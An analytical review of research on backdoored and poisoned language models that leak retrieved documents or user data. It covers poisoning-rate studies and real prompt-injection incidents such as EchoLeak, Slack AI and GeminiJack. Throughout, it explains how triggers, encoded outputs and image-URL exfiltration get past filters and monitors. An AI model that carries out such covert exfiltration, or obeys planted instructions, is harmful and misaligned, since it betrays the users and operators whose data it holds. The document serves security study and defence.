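Peng and colleagues published the study in 2024 and later revised it heavily. In the revised version, they poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on medical questions from MedQA, MMLU, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The retriever supplied three documents per question. Averaged over the four question sets, verbatim extraction succeeded for 81.6% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, 96.7% with Qwen 2.5 7B and 94.1% with Gemma 2B.

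Llama's average is lower because of PubMedQA, where the attack succeeded for only 30.6% of questions. This implies an average of about 98.6% on the other three sets. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since with 500 questions per set it would move a rate of 30.6% by only about 4 percentage points in either direction. PubMedQA also had the lowest success rates in the 2024 version, though only by a few points. Even with the same model, a backdoor's success rate can evidently depend heavily on the kind of question.

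Paraphrased extraction was less reliable, succeeding for 63.6% of questions on Gemma. The average ROUGE score was 66.4, compared with a ROUGE-L of 82.1 for verbatim extraction, so many of the paraphrases probably still shared much of the originals' wording.

### How the two versions differ

The 2024 version still circulates, and later work often repeats its claims. It used older generators and described the effect of fine-tuning on ordinary extraction requests differently.

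| | 2024 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2B |
| Main deployment setting | The operator fine-tunes the model on a public dataset and its own documents | The operator adopts a model already fine-tuned for the task |
| Verbatim extraction with the backdoor | 70% to 89%, depending on model and question set | Averages of 82% to 97%, depending on model |
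| Ordinary extraction requests after fine-tuning | Close to 0% | A partial and uneven drop |
| Backdoor on MedQA with an already fine-tuned model | 46.4% | 98.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the three requests in the 2024 version succeeded for 45% to 51% of MedQA questions with Llama 2 and for 40% to 46% with Vicuna. Peng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning cut all these rates to nearly zero. They concluded that it neutralised such requests, but the revised results do not support such a general conclusion.

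The near-zero rates may reflect how narrow the training was. Peng and colleagues trained the older models on medical questions for five passes, which could have made them answer almost any prompt as if it were another exam question. If a hospital fine-tuned its assistant on more varied tasks, the model might keep more of its ability to follow instructions and so be less protected. Peng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

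Even a rate of zero would apply only to the requests that Peng and colleagues tried. They combined each question with one of three fixed demands, taken from earlier work by Zeng, Qi, Chaudhari and their colleagues. But in *LeakDojo*, a generator that ignored one wording often complied with another. The backdoor therefore probably has a smaller advantage over an attacker who keeps changing the request than over these three demands.

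The two versions also number the three demands differently. Someone who looks up "prompt injection v1" in both would be comparing different requests.

The change in deployment setting matters more. In the 2024 version, the backdoor succeeded 46.4% of the time on MedQA when the operator adopted an already fine-tuned model, compared with 77.2% in the main setting. Peng and colleagues explained that training on the poisoned examples and the operator's own documents together makes the two more alike except for the trigger, which strengthens the backdoor. In the revised version, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with an already fine-tuned model, so any such disadvantage would be small.

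The 52-point difference has no single clear cause, because several other things changed between the versions. The later version uses newer generators and a larger share of poison than the 3% in the training data behind the 2024 figure of 77.2%. The 2024 version is also inconsistent about the 46.4%, which the text describes as verbatim extraction but the chart caption calls paraphrased. If the caption is right, the comparison may be between two different attacks.

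The revised result is more worrying for an operator, because adopting a finished model is easier than fine-tuning one. The hospital could be exposed without handling the poisoned dataset itself.

Some findings appear only in the 2024 version. Lengthening the trigger from one word to two raised the attack's success rate on MedQA from 77.2% to 89.4%. The backdoor also worked on questions from a dataset not used in fine-tuning. MMLU has no training set, so Peng and colleagues tested it with the models they had fine-tuned on MedMCQA. The attack succeeded for 79.7% of the MMLU questions with Llama 2 and 74.0% with Vicuna. However, both datasets contain medical multiple-choice questions, so this result shows transfer only between similar datasets.

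### What a successful extraction contains

Peng and colleagues count an output as verbatim extraction if its named entities overlap by more than 95% with those in one of the three documents. An output can pass this test without being an exact copy. For example, "The drug prevented strokes but not heart attacks" and "the drug prevented heart attacks but not strokes" contain the same medical terms but make opposite claims. A word-for-word copy that stopped a few lines early could also fail the test because it would be missing the last few terms.

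In practice, the high ROUGE scores suggest that most successes in the revised version were close copies. They also give a rough idea of how many documents leaked at a time. Suppose that the three documents are equally long, that the score compares the output with all three together, and that failed attempts score zero. An exact copy of one document then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, which gives

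ROUGE-L = 2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

A copy of two documents scores 0.8, and a copy of all three scores 1. In the 2024 version, the backdoor in Llama 2 had a success rate of 77.2% and an average ROUGE-L of 51.4 on MedQA. Dividing the ROUGE-L by the success rate gives about 0.67 per successful attempt, between the scores for one document and two. The same model's second highest ROUGE-L was 71.9, on MMLU, where the success rate was almost the same (79.7%). This gives 0.90 per successful attempt, between the scores for two documents and three. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore leak quite different amounts of text.

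The results for ordinary requests follow the same pattern. On MedQA, before fine-tuning, these requests succeeded about half the time, with ROUGE-L scores of 20 to 25. An attacker who copied a single document in half the attempts would get roughly the same scores. This comparison is an estimate, since real documents differ in length and failed attempts can still reproduce some text.

The test for paraphrases is looser. In the 2024 version, Peng and colleagues count a paraphrase as successful if it keeps more than 60% of the original's key entities. They chose this threshold because GPT-4 judged 100 samples and the ones it accepted had an average overlap of 61%. An average makes a poor threshold here, because many of the accepted samples must have been close to 60% or below it, so the rule could reject good paraphrases. It could also accept bad ones, but Peng and colleagues do not report how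 many of the samples GPT-4 rejected were above 60%.

The threshold also gives all entities equal weight. A paraphrased discharge letter that kept the drug names but lost the patient's name and diagnosis might meet it, while one that kept only the name and diagnosis would not, even though the second letter would do the patient more harm.

The tests could also expose at most 1,500 of the knowledge base's 23.9 million articles, or about 0.006%, because they used 500 questions with three documents each.

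The experiments sensibly used only public articles, so they exposed no secrets, but the results might differ for private records. Discharge letters contain names, dates and abbreviations that are rare in published articles, and several patients' letters may be nearly identical. A retriever might be worse at picking out a particular patient's letter, and a generator might mix up details from different letters.

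### Leaks without the trigger

In the revised version, the backdoor also made extraction requests without the trigger more successful, raising their success rate on MedMCQA from at most 1% to between 16% and 19%. The poisoned examples apparently made the model somewhat more likely to copy its documents in general.

People who know nothing about the backdoor could therefore extract documents from the hospital's model that a clean model would have withheld. The hospital might also notice that something was wrong if it tested the model with known extraction requests and compared its results with those of a cleanly fine-tuned copy. Without that comparison, a rate of 16% to 19% would look unremarkable, since many unpoisoned models comply far more often.

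### Patient conversations, e-mails and code

In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated both of Peng and colleagues' attacks on other kinds of data. They used about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors, 103,638 Enron e-mails and 457,461 Python functions. From each collection, they drew 10,000 examples for fine-tuning and 2,000 for testing, and used the rest as the knowledge base. The retriever again returned three documents per question. The main generators were three models of about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families.

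The researchers also tested an attack of their own, in which the trigger makes the generator output the documents in a reversible code. The attacker then has another language model decode the text. A filter that compares the output with the retrieved documents would find little overlap.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker publishes the generator and controls its training. They poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning examples, eight times the share in Peng and colleagues' revised version. Someone who can only add examples to a public dataset could hardly reach that share, so the results apply mainly to malicious or compromised model publishers.

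An extraction counted as successful if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5. The table gives the range of success rates across the three generators.

| Data | No attack | Ordinary request, no backdoor | Verbatim backdoor | Paraphrasing backdoor | Encoding backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient conversations | 0–1% | 3–10% | 94–100% | 60–77% | 91–100% |
| E-mails | 0% | 32–58% | 63–72% | 34–59% | 58–73% |
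| Code | 40–44% | 52–67% | 87–97% | 10–29% | 86–88% |

The verbatim backdoor worked on all three kinds of data, so Peng and colleagues' result does not depend on medical exam questions. Its advantage over an ordinary request varied widely. On patient conversations, it raised the success rate by 87 to 97 percentage points. On e-mails, the gain was only 14 points for Qwen and 9 for Llama, because a single fixed request already worked more than half the time on both. An attacker who wanted e-mails from a system with one of those models would have had little reason to plant a backdoor, unless the operator was watching for such requests.

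Paraphrasing did worse than the ordinary request on e-mails with Qwen, at 34% compared with 58%. The measure may be part of the reason, since even a faithful paraphrase can score below 0.5 on ROUGE-L. Chen and colleagues' figures for paraphrasing are therefore not comparable with those of Peng and colleagues, which are based on entities.

The results for code show a more serious problem with the measure. Even with unpoisoned generators and no attacker, 40% to 44% of requests counted as successful extractions. Chen and colleagues explain that functions with similar purposes tend to have similar syntax and structure, so an ordinary answer can resemble the retrieved code even when no one is trying to extract it. In their example, the normal answer to a programming request is identical to one of the three retrieved functions because the system found the right function and returned it, as a coding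 assistant should.

The paraphrasing backdoor's rate on code, 10% to 29%, is lower than the rate with no attack because a model that rewords its documents produces fewer matching sequences than one that writes ordinary code. Its score falls regardless of how much it reveals, so the lower rate does not mean that the backdoor made the system safer. For the verbatim backdoor, the increase of 46 to 54 points over the unpoisoned models indicates its effect on code better than the raw rates of 87% to 97%.

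A document decoded with a score above 0.5 can also contain errors in the details that make it sensitive. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks only for the dates of a golf tournament, but the encoding backdoor leaks the whole retrieved e-mail, including addresses and telephone numbers. In the header of the decoded e-mail, five of the seven e-mail addresses are misspelled. In a medical example, the original text recommends taking a drug twice daily, and the decoded version has "three daily". Someone who knew the people involved could probably correct the addresses, but the dose would be harder to correct because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

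Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trigger, an emoji, changed what the retriever fetched. After they added it to the questions, between 80.5% and 86.4% still retrieved the same three documents. In most other cases, only one document changed. The attacker can therefore still choose a subject through the wording of the question.

The encoding attack also worked on newer and larger models than the main three, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 2026 model Qwen 3.5 4B. On patient conversations, it succeeded for 97% to 100% of questions with each of these models. All of them, like Peng and colleagues' generators, had at most 8 billion parameters, so neither study shows how reliably the backdoor would work in the much larger models behind leading commercial assistants.

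### Agents that send data to the attacker

A model with access to tools such as web search or e-mail can send data to an outsider who cannot query the model, as the e-mail test in *Phantom* showed. A backdoor can make the model do this without a planted instruction.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained such backdoors into agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They used two benchmarks, a simulated customer-service desk for an online shop and a set of tasks on simulated websites. The trigger appeared in a tool's output or in a hidden part of a web page, so neither the user nor the attacker had to type it. It was supposed to make the agent send the user's personal details or the purpose of the task to the attacker's server. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent made the call to the attacker's address.

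On the customer-service benchmark, with 5% of the training examples poisoned, three Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters made the malicious call in about 99.7% of tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 47%, so larger models were not safer, at least within this family.

The leak did not prevent the agents from finishing their work. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the hidden action to visiting the attacker's website, the attack succeeded in 69% of web tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them. An operator would soon notice such a failure. A leak is easier to hide because one extra call that sends out data need not interfere with the task.

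An attacker can also poison an agent without access to its training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" on the records. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant an instruction in it. If the teacher follows the instruction, the record becomes a training example for the student. In the experiments, students trained on such records followed the same instruction in 100% of the customer-service tasks and 92% of the web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% before the training.

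In this last test, the trigger was the planted instruction itself. The student had become much more vulnerable to one particular prompt injection, rather than learning a hidden response to a harmless word. This still benefits an attacker who can put the same instruction on a page the student later reads.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes a backdoor that users set off themselves. An attacker publishes a free model for a particular group, such as people caring for relatives with dementia. The triggers are combinations of one to five words that these users would naturally type, such as the name of a drug. When a question contains all the words of a trigger, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user from earlier conversations, sends this to the attacker's server in a request that looks like an ordinary search, and then answers the question.

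Zhang and Pei tested models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters in three subject areas, using invented users in an isolated environment. The agents made the intended sequence of calls for 94% to 99% of questions that contained the trigger. Longer triggers worked slightly better. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

The success rate measures only whether the agent made the calls, so an agent that looked up the user's details and then sent out a garbled version would still count as a success. Chen and colleagues' decoded e-mails contained errors, so the accuracy of the stolen data would have been worth measuring separately.

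The agents rarely acted without the trigger. On 5,000 general questions, the false activation rate was at most 1.2% with one-word triggers and 0.3% with longer ones. But general questions seldom mention a dementia drug or streaming software. A harder test would have used questions from the same field containing some but not all of the trigger words. False activations on those questions would give the operator more chances to spot the unexplained requests.

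The attacker's server can also reply to the agent. Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to write replies that look like useful search results but steer the conversation towards details the attacker still lacks. They estimate from the success rates of the individual steps that five rounds would expose about 7.8 of the ten items in a user's profile. They did not observe this in conversations with real people, and they call it an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps cooperating. With a 50% chance in each round that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains active, their estimate falls to about 2.6 items.

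Both studies of agents targeted information about the user or the task, not a private document collection. The hospital's assistant could be exposed in a similar way if it had access to patients' files and unrestricted access to the internet, since a nurse's ordinary question could then start the leak. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to copy the files, and the agent studies show that it can learn to send data out, but an experiment combining the two steps would be needed to know how reliably they work together.

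### Theft of the fine-tuning data

A backdoor can also expose a developer's fine-tuning examples. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed that the publisher of a backdoored base model could later query a developer's fine-tuned version and recover up to 76.3% of its 5,000 private training questions exactly. The attack depends on training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default setting in several open-source frameworks. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes a related theft in which the attacker hides the backdoor in the code supplied with a model, without changing its parameters.

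## How much poison is needed

Studies usually give the amount of poison as a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites together the findings that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a language model and that five per question can mislead a RAG system. The 250 documents go into the model's training data, while the five, from Zou and colleagues' attack, go into a knowledge base and require no training.

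### Poisoning rates for generators that leak

In both versions of their study, Peng and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the fine-tuning examples on MedQA. The table gives the success rates for verbatim extraction and the 2024 model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

| Poisoned share of fine-tuning examples | 2024 version, Llama 2 7B | Exam accuracy, 2024 version | Revised version, Llama 3.1 8B |
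|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 77.2% | 40.9% | 97.6% |
| 5% | 85.3% | 43.0% | 98.4% |
| 7% | 98.1% | 43.0% | 99.0% |
| 9% | 98.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% |

Accuracy showed no steady decline in either version, so an operator who checked only exam scores would not notice the extra poison.

In the revised version, tripling the poison from 3% to 9% made little difference, gaining 1.8 percentage points, or nine of the 500 test questions. Peng and colleagues tested no rates between 0% and 3%, so the threshold is unknown and could be 2% or 0.2%.

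Converting the percentages into counts shows how much work this is for an attacker. The PubMedQA training set had 10,000 examples, so 5% of it is 500 examples and 3% is 300. Peng and colleagues do not state the size of the MedQA set, but in the 2024 version, fine-tuning took six hours on MedQA and four on PubMedQA, which suggests the two sets were roughly similar in size.

The number and share of poisoned examples don't fully determine how often a backdoor works. In the revised version, the PubMedQA and MedMCQA sets each had 500 poisoned examples out of 10,000, yet the backdoor in Llama 3.1 worked far less often on PubMedQA.

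In *RAGLeak*, Chen and colleagues used far more poison, with a default of 4,000 examples, or 40%. They tested rates from 1% to 100%. Success rose steeply until the rate reached about 20% to 40%, then levelled off, though the rise was more gradual on e-mails. Above 40%, the models' answers to ordinary requests got worse, especially at 80% and 100%.

This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result at 3%, because Chen and colleagues' backdoor requires the model to learn a harder task. The model must rewrite the retrieved text in a code that works letter by letter, but language models process text in tokens that often span several letters. Peng and colleagues' backdoor requires copying, which a language model can already do.

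The training method may also have raised the amount of poison needed. Chen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) than the one they used, which was the same as in Peng and colleagues' 2024 version.

In their appendix, Chen and colleagues give no poisoning rate for their repeats of Peng and colleagues' attacks. If they used the 40% default, the high success rates for copying don't show how little poison copying requires.

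### Whether the count or the share matters

Suppose an operator has 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 500 of them poisoned, and adds 90,000 clean ones. The poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the count is still 500. The extra data weakens the attack if success depends on the share of poisoned examples, but not if it depends on their number.

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned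 documents in the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of a poisoned generator. In one, a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In another, a trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That range is 5% to 9% of the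 smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^p)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 and solving for p gives

p = ln[ ln(n/2) / 0.223 ] / ln(1/0.9)

which is about 32 for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000. A dataset a hundred times larger therefore requires about a sixth more poison. The formula gives lower counts than the 50 to 90 found in the experiment, perhaps because 0.9 is a rounded figure, but the increase of a sixth does not depend on that constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data as well.

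A plausible explanation is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learns to do when the trigger is present. A certain number of training steps on poisoned examples may therefore be enough to teach the behaviour, however many clean steps come in between.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number rose from 20 to 90. Timing also matters. At the very end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 poisoned examples did not plant the backdoor, but 100 did.

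The number of passes over the data also affects comparisons between studies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models for one pass. Peng and colleagues trained for five passes in the 2024 version of their paper, so 300 poisoned examples would give the model 1,500 exposures.

### Later tests

Later studies support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they disagree about how many are needed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples and more than 90% of the time with 23. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 15 or fewer were enough for the backdoor to work reliably. However, the smaller model's fine-tuning set had only about 550 examples, so 23 made up 4.2% of it.

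A more complex behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send out the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

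Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that a larger clean dataset gives no protection. They never used more than 3,181 clean examples, so 750 poisoned ones were always at least 19% of the data. They showed that a high share of poisoned examples cannot make up for a low count, but did not test whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 clean ones.

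The useful amount of poison also had an upper limit. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models began to make the malicious call without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack that leaks fine-tuning data rather than retrieved documents. The attacker contributes examples that teach a model to produce a question when given a topic, then asks the finished model for questions on many topics. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,040 clean ones, about 1% of the total, the attacker recovered 8.8% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4% without poisoning, and 5.9% from another, up from 1.9%. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack remained effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

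The poison here strengthens a tendency the model already had, since some questions caused leaks without it. An attacker who wants a reliable response to a secret trigger may need more poison.

### Why 250 documents may not teach a model to copy

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments in which the poison made models produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this does not prove an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour with as few documents. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poison.

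Copying documents is harder than producing gibberish because the right output depends on the prompt. A model that produces gibberish can ignore everything except the trigger, and almost any nonsense succeeds. To leak documents, a model must find where they begin in a long prompt, reproduce hundreds of words in order and stop before the question. The trigger may also be a single word after several pages of text.

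The closest pretraining experiment used much more poison. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. One of their backdoors made the model repeat its prompt after a trigger. This backdoor survived the later training that turned the models into chatbots. It also revealed more of the prompt than handwritten requests to clean models did, at least when the attacker could try several times.

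A gibberish backdoor survived the same later training with only 0.001% poison, or one million tokens, about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The copying attack used 0.1% poison, about 240 times those 420,000 tokens. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues chose 0.1% for all their main attacks, so the gap does not measure how much harder copying is to teach.

Copying may still need little poison in fine-tuning, since a chatbot can already copy. Peng and colleagues' flat curve above 3% fits this. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would plant 30, 100 and 300 copying examples in fine-tuning sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million, with the same model and number of passes.

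### Why planted documents work at much smaller shares

A planted document can affect an answer without changing the model. It only has to outrank enough genuine documents to be retrieved when someone asks the right question, and the generator then receives its full text. A training example can affect the answer only through the small changes it made to the model's parameters, so many examples have to push in the same direction before the model's behaviour changes.

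In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), one attack placed a poisoned passage in the top ten results for 86.4% of questions when the collection held 100,000 passages, and for 74.2% when it held 21 million. The larger collection had 210 times as many passages, so a success rate proportional to the poisoned share would have fallen below 1%. The share of changed answers fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, probably because the generator also received more competing evidence.

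The effect on the generator depends on the poisoned share of the retrieved text. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that retrieving more genuine documents can reduce this share without changing the poisoned share of the whole knowledge base.

The comparison between documents and training examples also depends on how many questions the attacker wants to affect. At five documents per question, an attacker needs 500 documents to target 100 questions, the same as the number of poisoned examples when 5% of a 10,000-example training set is poisoned. A backdoor in the generator works on any question that contains the trigger.

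### When "small" is a fair description

The table compares the quantities. The measures of success differ too much for the results in the last column to rank the attacks.

| Study | What is poisoned | Count | Rate | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Knowledge base | 5 documents per question | 0.0002% of the knowledge base per question | Attacker's answer appears | 97% |
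| Chaudhari and colleagues | Knowledge base | 1 document per trigger | About 0.00001% of the knowledge base | Document in the top five | 89–100% |
| Xue and colleagues | Knowledge base | 10 documents per topic | 0.04% of the knowledge base | GPT-4 refuses to answer | 74.6% |
| Xu, Hua and Xiao | Retriever's training data | About 2,750 examples | 9.1% of training examples | Fall in answer quality (F1) | 18.8–30.9 points |
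| Peng and colleagues, revised | Generator's fine-tuning data | 300 per 10,000 examples | 3% of fine-tuning examples | At least one document copied | 97.6% on MedQA |
| Chen and colleagues | Generator's fine-tuning data | 4,000 examples | 40% of fine-tuning examples | Decoded text has ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 58–100% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining data | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% of training tokens | Gibberish after the trigger | Worked at all four model sizes |
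| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5's fine-tuning data | 50–90 examples | 0.05–9% of fine-tuning examples | Answer in German | Above 80% |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Pretraining data | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of training tokens | Prompt repeated | Survived chatbot training |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Agent's fine-tuning data | About 1,000 examples | At least 24% of fine-tuning examples | Malicious call on 90% of triggered requests | Common from this count |
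| Furukawa and Oprea | Fine-tuning data | 50 examples | 1% of fine-tuning examples | Training questions recovered | 2.4% rose to 8.8% |

One to five documents per question is a small number for a knowledge base that takes in public web pages, since one person could write them in an afternoon.

Pretraining data is similarly open to attack. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is 40,000 items, so 250 documents would be a small number to poison in a text collection with the same weakness.

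The 0.1% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used for copying would be harder to reach, although they consider it achievable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that editing 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. At that ratio, poisoning 0.1% of Dolma through Wikipedia alone would mean altering about 2.4% of the encyclopedia's tokens.

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller and often easier to inspect. An attacker who wants to poison 3% to 5% of a 10,000-example medical dataset must get 300 to 500 examples accepted. That is feasible for the dataset's publisher, a contractor who supplies a large batch, or someone with many accounts on a crowdsourcing site, but harder for an ordinary contributor.

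The share of poisoned examples affects the risk of discovery, even if their number determines whether the backdoor works. If a hospital employee reads 100 random examples from a dataset that is 5% poisoned, the chance of seeing no poisoned ones is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the dataset is 0.1% poisoned, the chance is about 90%. An attacker would therefore benefit if the victim merged the poisoned dataset into a much larger one, provided the number of poisoned examples stayed high enough for the backdoor to work. Peng and colleagues' verbatim examples would also look odd to a careful reader, because the "answer" repeats the supplied documents instead of answering the question.

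An attacker who publishes a finished model, as in Chen and colleagues' study, can use any poisoning rate, as long as the model remains useful and the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger.

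## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far used systems the researchers built themselves. Evidence from products in everyday use is scarcer and varies in strength. Some researchers show only that an attack works on a product, as with ChatRTX and custom GPTs. If the vendor then changes the product, the change confirms the flaw. The best evidence that an attack matters in practice is its use by outsiders for their own gain.

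### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented flaw is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's e-mails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins when an outsider sends an employee one e-mail containing instructions for the language model. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections failed to catch these instructions.

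The attacker does not know what the employee will ask or which embedding model Copilot uses. The e-mail is long so that the system will split it into chunks, each with its own embedding. Each part opens with a different workplace subject, such as taking leave, and then repeats the instructions, so one e-mail is close to many questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif achieved something similar by optimising one document for each cluster of questions, but Aim's researchers needed no optimisation and no access to the retriever.

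Later, the employee asks Copilot about one of these subjects. Copilot retrieves part of the e-mail along with internal documents and puts both in the prompt. The model follows the planted instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the stolen text, to the attacker. Microsoft had restricted links and images in Copilot's answers, but Aim's researchers found ways around them. They could also stop Copilot from citing the e-mail as a source.

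Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link, but the employee does have to ask a question that makes the system retrieve the e-mail. Ravia reports that it came up for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

The attack could expose anything in the model's prompt, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched, but not the rest of the mailbox. If a nurse at the hospital asked such an assistant about annual leave, the prompt would contain the leave policy and the attacker's e-mail. It would contain a discharge letter only if the retriever had also fetched one or the nurse had discussed one earlier in the conversation.

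Aim's researchers contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by university researchers Reddy and Gujral, describes the same route, in which one crafted e-mail gets past several protections in turn.

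### Slack and Gemini

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an earlier case, from August 2024. Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Slack AI answers questions using its messages. The attacker, who needed an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the person asking had never joined.

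In the demonstration, a user had stored an API key (a kind of password for software) in a private channel. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the user's message and the attacker's. It then displayed a false error message with a link that contained the key, and clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the private channel, so the user could not easily tell where the link came from.

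Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour. This was true but did not address the problem that a stranger's message and a private one ended up in the same prompt. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) stated a day later that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, but one day is a short time to rule out earlier misuse.

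Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, had a flaw with a potentially wider reach. Noma Security discovered it in June 2025 and named it GeminiJack. The attacker hid instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an e-mail, and an employee's routine search retrieved them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that the instructions made Gemini search the company's data again for terms the attacker had chosen. As in EchoLeak, the results left the company in the address of an image.

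The second search removed a limit that applied to EchoLeak, because the attacker no longer depended on what the employee's question had fetched. An instruction could ask for e-mails from the sales department, to use SC Media's example, even if the employee had asked about something else. The attack could reach only the data sources the organisation had connected to Gemini, but these might include its e-mail, calendars and documents.

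Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because there were no reports of actual harm. The classification relies on press coverage, so it adds little to what Google and Noma had already disclosed.

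Similarly, Rootshell's *Google Gemini Calendar Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Miggo used calendar invitations to manipulate Gemini's answers. Google does not expect a permanent fix for this kind of problem, according to Gavish's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026).

The attacks on Copilot, Slack AI and Gemini Enterprise almost certainly worked, since the vendors issued fixes. But researchers need only one working example to publish a report, and they rarely report the products they failed to break. Such reports therefore cannot show what share of assistants is vulnerable or how often an attack on a vulnerable one would succeed.

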